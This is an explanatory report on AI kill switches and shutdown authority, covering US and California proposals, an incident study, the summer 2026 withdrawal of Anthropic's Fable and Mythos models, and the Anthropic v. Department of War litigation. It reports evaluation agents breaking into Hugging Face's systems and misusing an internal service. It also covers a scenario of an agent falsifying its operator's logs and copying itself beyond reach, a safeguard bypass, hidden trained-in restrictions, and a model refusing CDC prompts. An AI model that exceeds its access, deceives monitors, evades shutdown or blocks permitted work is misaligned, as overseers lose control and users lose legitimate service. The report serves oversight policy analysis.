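**Penalties.** A company that violates the emergency provisions faces fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. For the smallest company covered, which earns $500 million a year from the system, the larger maximum is almost fifteen times a day's revenue. For a company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from it, that maximum is less than a day's revenue. Some companies could therefore afford to pay the fine for a while, but the department could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could go to court.

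**Secrecy.** Nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill is exempt from federal, state, local and tribal freedom-of-information laws.

So the government would order the stop and the company would carry it out. The German broadcaster DW also noted in July 2026 that even if the bill passes, it will rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The bill would add nothing to the government's row of the access matrix. It would give the Secretary the right to demand a stop from someone who has the stop right, but it wouldn't require the company to say who that is or to keep anyone on call to receive the demand.

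### Could Homeland Security check before an emergency?

The bill requires only one check, an audit that happens after a company has been ordered to stop its system and has confirmed that it obeyed. Until then, nobody is required to find out whether the switch exists or who can use it. A company could go years without an incident and never be audited.

The bill does, however, let the department subpoena documents, take testimony under oath and conduct investigations "with respect to this section", which includes the duty to maintain shutdown capability. An official wouldn't have to wait for an incident to demand a list of everyone at Birch who holds a shutdown credential, then question the on-call engineer about how a shutdown would work at two in the morning. The power to investigate might also extend to watching a drill, and the yearly rule on shutdown capability might require one, though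 neither is in the text.

A determined department could learn a lot this way, but the bill makes the power optional and sets no schedule for using it, so the department might never try. A subpoena also tends to produce only what a company knows about itself, and Birch has forgotten the contractor's login. To find it, investigators would have to examine the accounts directly, which takes technical staff and a reason to look.

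The grace period excuses a technical defect that puts a company in violation if the company corrects it within thirty days of discovery. This sensibly protects a company that tests its switch, finds it broken and repairs it in time. But a company that never tests its switch won't discover a defect, so its thirty days never start, and it takes a risk only if it expects the department to check.

The public might learn nothing from even a thorough investigation, because the secrecy clause stops people from using freedom-of-information laws to get a company's submissions. The clause doesn't expressly forbid the department to publish its own conclusions, such as a statement that a named company stopped its system within ten minutes of an unannounced order, but nothing in the bill requires it to do so. Keeping the underlying details secret makes sense because they would help an intruder, but a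 statement like that would reveal very little.

### Other American proposals

California nearly enacted a shutdown law two years earlier. S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training run and every derivative under their control. According to Perez, it went further than Lieu and Moran's bill in two respects. Developers would have had to state in advance the conditions under which they would use the shutdown, and operators of large computing clusters would in some circumstances have needed a shutdown capability too. Observers could have used a published list of those conditions to learn something about permission inside the company, where it is usually hardest to see.

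In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on September 18, Newsom told a state agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by November 16. One option the agency had to assess was requiring a kill switch for frontier models and having an independent organization keep verifying the switch's "efficacy". Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described this as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

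The order's preamble cites as reasons apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also notes that people in the industry were asking for stricter regulation and blames the President and Congress for failing to act. Five days later, Newsom named four outside advisers. In *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), one of them, former White House digital chief Jason Goldman, described who verifies a laboratory's safety claims as one of the hardest questions in the field.

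California's proposal fixes the timing problem in the federal bill because a verifier would check the switch continually, not just after an emergency. But the verifier would be checking "efficacy", so it could confirm every month that the switch halts the model, using the same engineer's login each time, without ever asking who else has a login or whether a regulator could get through at night. The order also doesn't address who could tell a company to use the switch. If the legislature takes up the idea, adding a few words about access would make the verifier's reports much more useful to outsiders.

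None of this binds a developer yet. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom released the recommendations on November 18 and promoted the kill switch. But the order only commissioned advice. The verifiers would also take time to arrive, since the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria and application procedures for becoming one.

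Other kill-switch proposals in Congress include Senate bill S. 5417 and legislation from Representative Kean. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues list both alongside Lieu and Moran's bill and Newsom's order, and note that some of the proposals would also authorize officials to order a stop. Requiring a switch gives a company the ability to stop its system, but outsiders may order a stop only if the law also authorizes them to. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that the current push for kill switches leaves dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that is justified.

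### Cutting the power

Officials who can't get an AI company to cooperate might hope to cut off its electricity, since the power source is well known and the utility doesn't need the company's password to do it.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI system. If the private firms involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

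Colgan and colleagues rank six responses, which different parties control. Developers and deployers monitor the system. Developers and cloud providers can revoke its credentials or disconnect it from the network. The developer can shut down the model, and the data center's operator can shut down the facility. After that, someone would have to compel network companies to cut off the data center, which requires reaching every one of many private parties. Disconnecting the electrical grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

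A utility could follow a lawful order to cut a data center's power and open the right breaker, but the AI system might keep running on the data center's own generators or batteries. Backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. To shut off that backup power, officials would need the cooperation of the data center's operator, whose refusal might have been why they went to the utility.

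In the paper's main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it at a rented data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The developer's license restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the running agent. The scenario is less extreme than the end of the world, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

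The AI Kill Switch Act might not help here, because the firm isn't a covered company if it earns less than $500 million a year from the system. The developer may well be covered, but it can't stop this copy. The department could change the definitions to include such firms, but it would have to do so before the emergency. Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

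The paper diagnoses problems in American law and leaves open that a power cut could sometimes be useful. It assumes that the agent can't quickly move to other machines. If the agent can copy itself faster than officials can find it and issue an order, even a perfect electricity law wouldn't stop it.

Perez would close part of the gap by creating emergency powers over infrastructure, such as computing providers and the companies that host models. In each order, the agency would identify the activity to stop and give its reasons, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. He would also require an interruption plan before deployment, binding on every party whose cooperation is needed to stop the system. The plan would have to list the parties who can stop the system, so if outsiders could read it, they would learn most of what they want to know.

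### Reading permission from a statute

In Korea, no agency head could use article 60(3) to stop the wholesaler's agent, because its order of garden hoses doesn't threaten anyone's life or body. In Vietnam, the state agency could step in only if the episode counted as a serious incident. The EU's stop-button requirement is for high-risk systems, and an agent that restocks a warehouse probably isn't one. The wholesaler is too small to be covered by the American bill. Even if it were covered, the episode would have to cause $100 million of damage or meet another of the bill's definitions of an incident.

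A few hours of reading the statutes can answer some questions about who may order a stop quite well, including who may not. But those answers may be incomplete, because a general law may grant a power that the AI laws leave out. Perez's survey deliberately excluded general laws, and a reader of American AI statutes in May 2026 would have found nothing to suggest that an export-control directive could make two models unavailable to everyone a month later. Courts can also issue injunctions without an AI statute.

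Suppose the agent books operations for a hospital in Seoul instead, and starts cancelling urgent surgery. The head of any central agency could request an emergency shutdown, and the company would need good cause to refuse. The observer can establish this from article 60 alone, but would need other evidence to find out whether the company ever installed an emergency shutdown, which engineer can trigger it, and whether any agency head has a phone number for the company that someone answers at night.

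## What past stops show about who could act

A past stop is evidence of access, because somebody must have been able to cause it. If an official in Seoul once got through to the company and the agent stopped, outsiders would learn more from that than from article 60.

For his incident study, Perez looked for such stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near harms involving AI, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. He used the May 2026 version, which listed 1,480 incidents since 2003, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400 for whether the AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where the models disagreed, he applied fixed rules, and he personally decided the disputed cases that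 involved agents or physical harm. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241. The last column shows what each category suggests about direct access, and isn't part of the coding.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Who probably triggered the stop |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | The operator or developer |
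| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | The operator, on instruction |
| A court order | 41 | The operator, on instruction |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | The provider |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | Nobody; it fired automatically |

Orders and provider cut-offs make up 133 of the 241 stops, or 55%. The operator usually carries out an order, as it does under the statutes, so the 99 orders are mostly evidence of access through the operator. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, presumably without direct access to the system. Only the 34 cut-offs suggest that an outside party had direct access, and they account for 14% of the stops and less than 3% of all the incidents.

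The coding rules also covered who triggered each stop, which would be the most useful information here, but Perez didn't measure how well the two models agreed on who it was.

### What was missing when nothing stopped

Of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred, Perez found 340 in which a stop was available but nobody used it, and 632 in which a stop was possible but absent. Among the latter, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. He found no incidents in which stopping was impossible in principle.

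His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years, although critics had documented its errors and racial skew and defendants had challenged it. Ignoring a score takes no special technology, but no institution had the job of reviewing the program and withdrawing it.

The opposite result for agents rests on only 35 incidents where an agent could have had a stop but didn't. Technology was missing in 30 of them, but 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents like the wholesaler's. A self-driving car that fails to see a truck needs better hazard detection, which is a different problem from nobody being able to find an ordering agent's keys at night.

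Agents were also more likely to be stopped: 32% of them were, compared with 18% of other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. It may also matter that many of the agents were vehicles, which often need a permit that an agency can suspend.

### How reliable are the counts?

The two models gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether the AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is luck. If most incidents have no stop, two coders who guess "no stop" most of the time will often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

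kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. Working backwards from the 0.46 gives about 63% agreement by chance alone on what stopped the system. The models got a little under halfway from there to complete agreement.

Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, even if raters mostly agree. "No stop" dominates here, which is a reasonable explanation for the 0.46. It is less convincing for the 0.32 on feasibility, the question closest to who could have acted, because those answers were spread more evenly.

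There is no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology, and the split depends heavily on one convention. Perez classified deepfakes and other generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing were a duty to remove it and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance would classify many of these cases as technical gaps.

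Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The definition of a stop is also unclear. His rules exclude withdrawals after the harm is complete, so he doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a child. But he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. I find it hard to see why he treats the two cases differently.

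The database is biased toward harms that people noticed and reported, and half of its incidents date from 2024 or later. If an engineer halts a faulty system before anybody gets hurt, the company has little reason to announce it, so the stop is unlikely to appear in the database. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often dangerous AI systems go unstopped. Perez also found only two cases of systems that resisted, so the recorded stops are weak evidence about systems that would try to prevent a stop.

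For the question of access, though, the study's main limitation is that both coders were outside observers working from published reports. Journalists who write that nobody stopped a system seldom know who had the login. If a night engineer could have halted one of these systems in a minute, but nobody told her there was a problem and reporters never heard of her, the coders might well have recorded that no stop existed. The study is therefore better evidence of who has stopped AI systems than of who could have. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are much more fully documented.

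### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Two days later, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report of a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell access to its models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

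Accounts differ on how much time the government then gave Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get the company to pull its latest model. An Anthropic source said that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Both accounts could be true. The models stayed up past 2:30, when the ninety minutes would have ended.

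The written order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect immediately and led to a stop in a little over four and a half hours, with users losing access to Fable by about ten o'clock. The only deadline given in minutes was a spoken one, which only one side has described, and it passed without a stop.

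Anthropic spent some of that time working out what the letter meant. As written, it required a license before any foreign national could use the models, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. According to an official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realized that the models would have to go offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, who replied that this was the goal. The company might have been able to shut the models down much faster if it had received a plain instruction to do so.

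**The legal basis.** The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a license for a particular export. Contrary to Perez's account, this letter is public and states a legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published it on June 16. The letter cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cites section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers exports that might serve the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

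Neither fits very well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that remote access to software in the cloud isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over such access. The rule about military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown does grant that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for its concern. Supporters of the order could also argue that foreign rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, so giving them access amounts to giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review considers that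 argument a stretch.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have it set aside, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In July, the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

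Anthropic carried out the stop. No published account describes government staff accessing a server. Customers could also reach Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and Anthropic hasn't said whose employees cut off access there.

**How access returned.** Turning the models back on took more people than turning them off. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the National Security Agency and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its first fixes inadequate, according to the official's account in Axios. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter as a response to Anthropic's work on the risks. Agency heads gradually approved the changes. The controls ended on June 30, according to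 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after it disappeared, and Anthropic promised to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

### What the withdrawal revealed

The withdrawal showed that the Commerce Secretary could get a commercial AI model taken down worldwide in one evening. By the official's account, an order succeeded after hours of persuasion that morning had failed.

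Government requests may have become more effective afterwards. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest, according to Perez. The request rested on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI had received no order of this kind. A person familiar with the Anthropic episode had already predicted to Axios that companies wouldn't defy the White House again. But delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a running product, so OpenAI's compliance doesn't clearly show that requests had become more effective.

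The withdrawal also showed that Anthropic could disable a model for everyone within hours but couldn't, at short notice, disable it only for foreigners, as the order required. It therefore cut off all users, including Americans, whom the letter didn't cover.

Amazon's role would have been especially hard to foresee. Amazon had no authority over Anthropic, and although it may have been able to switch off the models on its own platform, it couldn't have switched off Anthropic's own services. Yet the models were gone about a day after Amazon made a phone call. An access matrix doesn't list personal contacts such as the Treasury Secretary, who was the first official to hear about the report, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

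Outsiders still don't know which Anthropic employees could disable the models, how many of them had to agree, or whether they could have met a ninety-minute deadline. Nobody found out what the government could have done if Anthropic had refused. The episode involved models that Anthropic offered to its customers, so it doesn't show whether the company could switch off Claude on military networks, a question it has disputed with the Pentagon in court.

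### Hugging Face and the unknown operator

In June, everyone knew which company to call, but Hugging Face didn't know the following month, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems.

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. The company explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had detected an intruder with access to some internal datasets and credentials. It had closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It used an AI model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the intrusion in hours, which would normally take days. From these events it could tell that the intruder was a system of autonomous agents and which credentials they had touched, but not which model they ran on or who was operating them.

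Hugging Face was able to lock the agents out because it had direct access to its own servers, but it had no way to halt the agents themselves. OpenAI kept running the same evaluation until July 19. If the agents had moved on to another victim after July 13, nothing Hugging Face had done would have prevented it.

A law wouldn't have helped much either. Even if a U.S. statute had let an official order any operator to shut down a dangerous system within ten minutes, the official wouldn't have known on July 16 where to send the order. The Federal Aviation Administration could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 because it knew which airlines flew it, but an agent may carry nothing that identifies its operator.

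On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realized that agents that OpenAI operated and could stop were behind it.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal research systems. Staff traced it to the evaluation and began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

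The next day, they examined files that the agents had left in a storage account with another company and found credentials belonging to Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in on its systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders, and told Hugging Face the same day and the public on July 21.

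Identifying the operator took nine days from the start of the intrusion and happened partly by chance. The July 19 alert came from activity against OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, the two companies might have kept investigating separately for some time. It isn't clear whether the server's name alone would have meant anything to Hugging Face.

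### An earlier chance to stop

People inside OpenAI had been able to stop the evaluation all along. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in the research systems. Responders linked it to a run of the same evaluation, in which agents were using an internal service in unintended ways. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't required. After a related outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

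In Perez's terms, the stop on June 27 was available but not used. The engineers had a switch, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they lacked permission to use it, but they didn't think the situation was serious enough. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of what the agents were doing either. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

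Even after OpenAI knew what had happened, it needed time to find everything it wanted to stop. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with the model family responsible for most of the attack. They then found another version from the same family still in light use, and shut it down on July 29. An outsider who had asked OpenAI on July 25 whether all of these models were off might have received an honest but wrong answer, much as Birch would give an honest but incomplete list of who can reach its shutdown account. OpenAI has since announced clearer rules about who decides on a shutdown.

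The incident also showed that the party that needs a stop and the operator that can carry it out may not know to contact each other. Hugging Face, an outside party, urgently needed a stop but for about a week had no operator to ask. OpenAI had the direct access that Hugging Face needed, but didn't know that anyone outside needed it to act. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies connected. A less capable victim might have had to wait for an operator that wasn't looking for it.

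### Why the evidence arrives with the crisis

All this would have been useful to know before June, but hardly anyone could have learned it by watching. Anthropic had no reason to withdraw a new model from its customers just to show that it could, and the government had no reason to test a doubtful reading of export law without an emergency. A company that someone else's agents might attack can't practice finding their operator if it doesn't know the agents exist.

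Some of the important facts existed before the crises, but only inside the companies. The crises added pressure to explain them. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality when it released the models on June 9, and outsiders learned this on the night of the withdrawal. The advice not to stop the evaluation dates from June 27, and outsiders learned of it when OpenAI published its technical report in late August.

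Members of Congress needed that pressure as much as anyone. Six days after the order to Anthropic, a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) to the Commerce Department relied on public accounts and conversations with experts to describe the order's legal form. On August 10, nearly three weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure, twenty-nine members wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they were still asking when the company had learned of the break-in, when it had fully stopped the agents, and at what point it could have halted them.

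Explanations given under pressure can be self-serving. An unnamed person at Anthropic reported the ninety-minute deadline, and an unnamed official reported the hours of persuasion. Each account makes the speaker's side look more reasonable. OpenAI wrote its own report while Congress was asking whether the company had been negligent. The report is more credible because it includes the embarrassing decision of June 27, but outsiders can't tell what else the company considered including. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated independently, but they studied the agents' behavior, not who at OpenAI could have stopped the agents.

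The evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and says it will quickly notify officials of serious ways around its safeguards, so the next dispute may begin differently. The company may also have learned to sort its users by nationality. If a court rejected the Commerce Department's reading of export law, the method that worked on June 12 might no longer be available. OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the attack and begun rebuilding much of the system it ran on.

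Before the launch, a regulator or a large customer could have asked Anthropic how long it would take to cut off one group of users without cutting off the rest. A truthful answer would have shown, before any crisis, that the company couldn't do this at short notice.

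## The court dispute over whether Anthropic could switch off Claude on military networks

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had Anthropic's Claude models running on its own systems. In March 2026, a senior official told a court that Anthropic might shut them off during a military operation. Anthropic swore that it had no means of doing so. Outsiders usually worry that they can't stop an AI system, but in this case the military and its contractors operated the system, and the department worried that an outsider, the model's supplier, could stop it.

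The dispute began over a contract. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of contracts for national security systems.

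### What the department feared

The department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the military had crossed one of its red lines.

The worry had some basis. Anthropic had made clear that giving up the last two limits would go against its founding purpose, so it had a motive to object. By Michael's account, its leaders also said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. A commander who heard all this might reasonably wonder whether the software would still work the next day, and if it failed, soldiers could die before anyone found a replacement.

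Watching Claude work wouldn't settle the matter, because a supplier could in principle train a model to behave normally in every exercise and refuse only when the circumstances matched a forbidden use. Until those circumstances arose, the model would look the same as one without that training, much as Birch looked the same as Alder.

A live shutdown and a hidden restriction require different evidence. Anthropic would need some connection to the system running a model to shut it off during an operation, but it could train a hidden restriction into the model before delivery and need no contact with the model afterward.

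There was little evidence that Anthropic had bad intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection to the operation in question, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But such assurances don't show that Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off.

### Anthropic's sworn answer

In March, Anthropic answered under oath that it had no back door, no remote kill switch and no login to the military's systems, and that it could update a model only with the government's approval. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, described the arrangement in a longer declaration (a written statement under oath) that also covers events in April. As the court summarized it, deployment works like this:

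1. Anthropic trains a model and provides it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Its role in the deployment goes no further.
2. The department and outside cloud providers test the model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, though it responds to feedback.
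3. Once in use, the model is static. It doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
4. Anthropic can't patch the model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which then goes through the same testing and approval.

Anthropic can't read the military's prompts either. Claude Gov, the version the military uses, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two remaining restrictions are therefore only promises in a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't directly see whether the military keeps them.

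If this is right, Anthropic's row in the access matrix has an empty cell in the column for the military's servers.

### How the claim fared in court

Hegseth's department had used two different statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin heard one challenge in the district court in California. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

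In the California case, the government soon stopped raising the risk of a live shutdown. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates.

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the designation and the orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The injunction left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't seek an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

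The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. They could do so without deciding whether Anthropic could switch Claude off. Anthropic had also pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by calling Claude a danger while wanting to keep using it for up to six months. It was, although a military that depends on a product may be unable to remove it overnight even if it distrusts the supplier.

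In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22, Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its own contractors. Miller and Swift (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that the company also told the court it has no access to Claude, and no "kill switch", once the department deploys the model.

At the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges seemed to care more about whether Claude was predictable than about whether Anthropic could access it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Anthropic's evidence about access didn't address these concerns, because a supplier with no access could still deliver an unpredictable model.

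By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden flaws. They wrote that whether the company had real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, mainly because she found that the government had punished it for its public statements. The government had originally relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems. She wrote that it was "now clear that Anthropic undisputedly lacks any such access" and cited "unrebutted evidence that it lacks any technological means to access or control deployed models". The government no longer claimed to have evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model during an operation, and she took this as a concession that the risk was "entirely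 unfounded".

### How much "undisputedly" proves

Summary judgment lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. "Undisputedly" therefore means the government offered no contrary evidence. The finding rests on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, not on an inspection of the military's servers. For one group of claims, Judge Lin treated Ramasamy's declaration only as background and noted that her conclusion didn't depend on it.

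This is still far better evidence than a press release. Ramasamy risked prosecution if he lied. More importantly, the department opposing him had its own access to the system and a strong reason to prove him wrong. If a connection ran from Anthropic into military networks, the department was better placed than anyone to find it, and finding it would have supported the central claim of Michael's memo. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

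The most likely explanation for the government's silence is that the department had no evidence to present. A live shutdown was the most alarming danger in the original memo, and courts can receive secret evidence in private. Still, the government's lawyers may not have wanted to discuss classified networks, or may have thought that model poisoning was easier to argue.

Ramasamy could also have been honest but mistaken, as Birch would be if it swore that only its on-call engineer could stop its agent. But his claim is more reliable than Birch's because it depends on where the model runs, not on a complete list of logins. If Anthropic has no connection to the military's servers, forgotten credentials don't matter. The department can also check for a connection itself, whereas Birch's customers can't check Birch's accounts.

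The finding covers only Anthropic. Claude reaches the military through other companies' platforms, and the text posted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* traces its use by defense and intelligence agencies to a partnership with the software company Palantir that began in November 2024. A contractor or cloud provider that runs the model may well be able to halt it. The dispute wasn't about those companies, so the court had no reason to find out which of them could halt the model or how fast. A lawsuit produces evidence on the points the two sides dispute, so outside observers can't rely on it to answer other questions.

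The finding also covers only the arrangements in place when the witnesses signed their declarations, and the department could change those arrangements by buying a different kind of service. The 2025 negotiations were about putting Claude on another military platform, GenAI.mil. Anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic could cut off Claude there would have to check that platform separately.

Getting even this much evidence took six months, from the February orders to the August ruling. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Judge Lin concluded that the department had misunderstood how the technology works and that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" the misunderstanding. If the department had asked the company a few questions in February and then checked its own network connections, it might have obtained much the same evidence about access.

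### Control without a login

Critics of the ruling reply that a supplier can have control without a login. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

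The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument on September 25, when it upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas summarized the grounds for the department's concern. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Katsas did not mention a remote switch in this summary.

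The two courts could therefore disagree about the designations without disagreeing about access. They also applied different statutes. The one before Judge Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person".

Built-in restrictions matter because a model that refuses a task can halt part of an operation without anyone at Anthropic acting at the time. Judge Lin described a case from 2025 in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that Anthropic's training decisions can unintentionally interrupt a customer's work much later. Claude Gov has different safeguards, however, so the military would not necessarily get the same refusals.

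Evidence about logins can't rule out a restriction deliberately hidden in the model. Testing helps, and Judge Lin noted that the department tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for and offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. But testers find only the refusals they think to provoke, so a hidden restriction could go unnoticed through many ordinary prompts. The same is true of other suppliers' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

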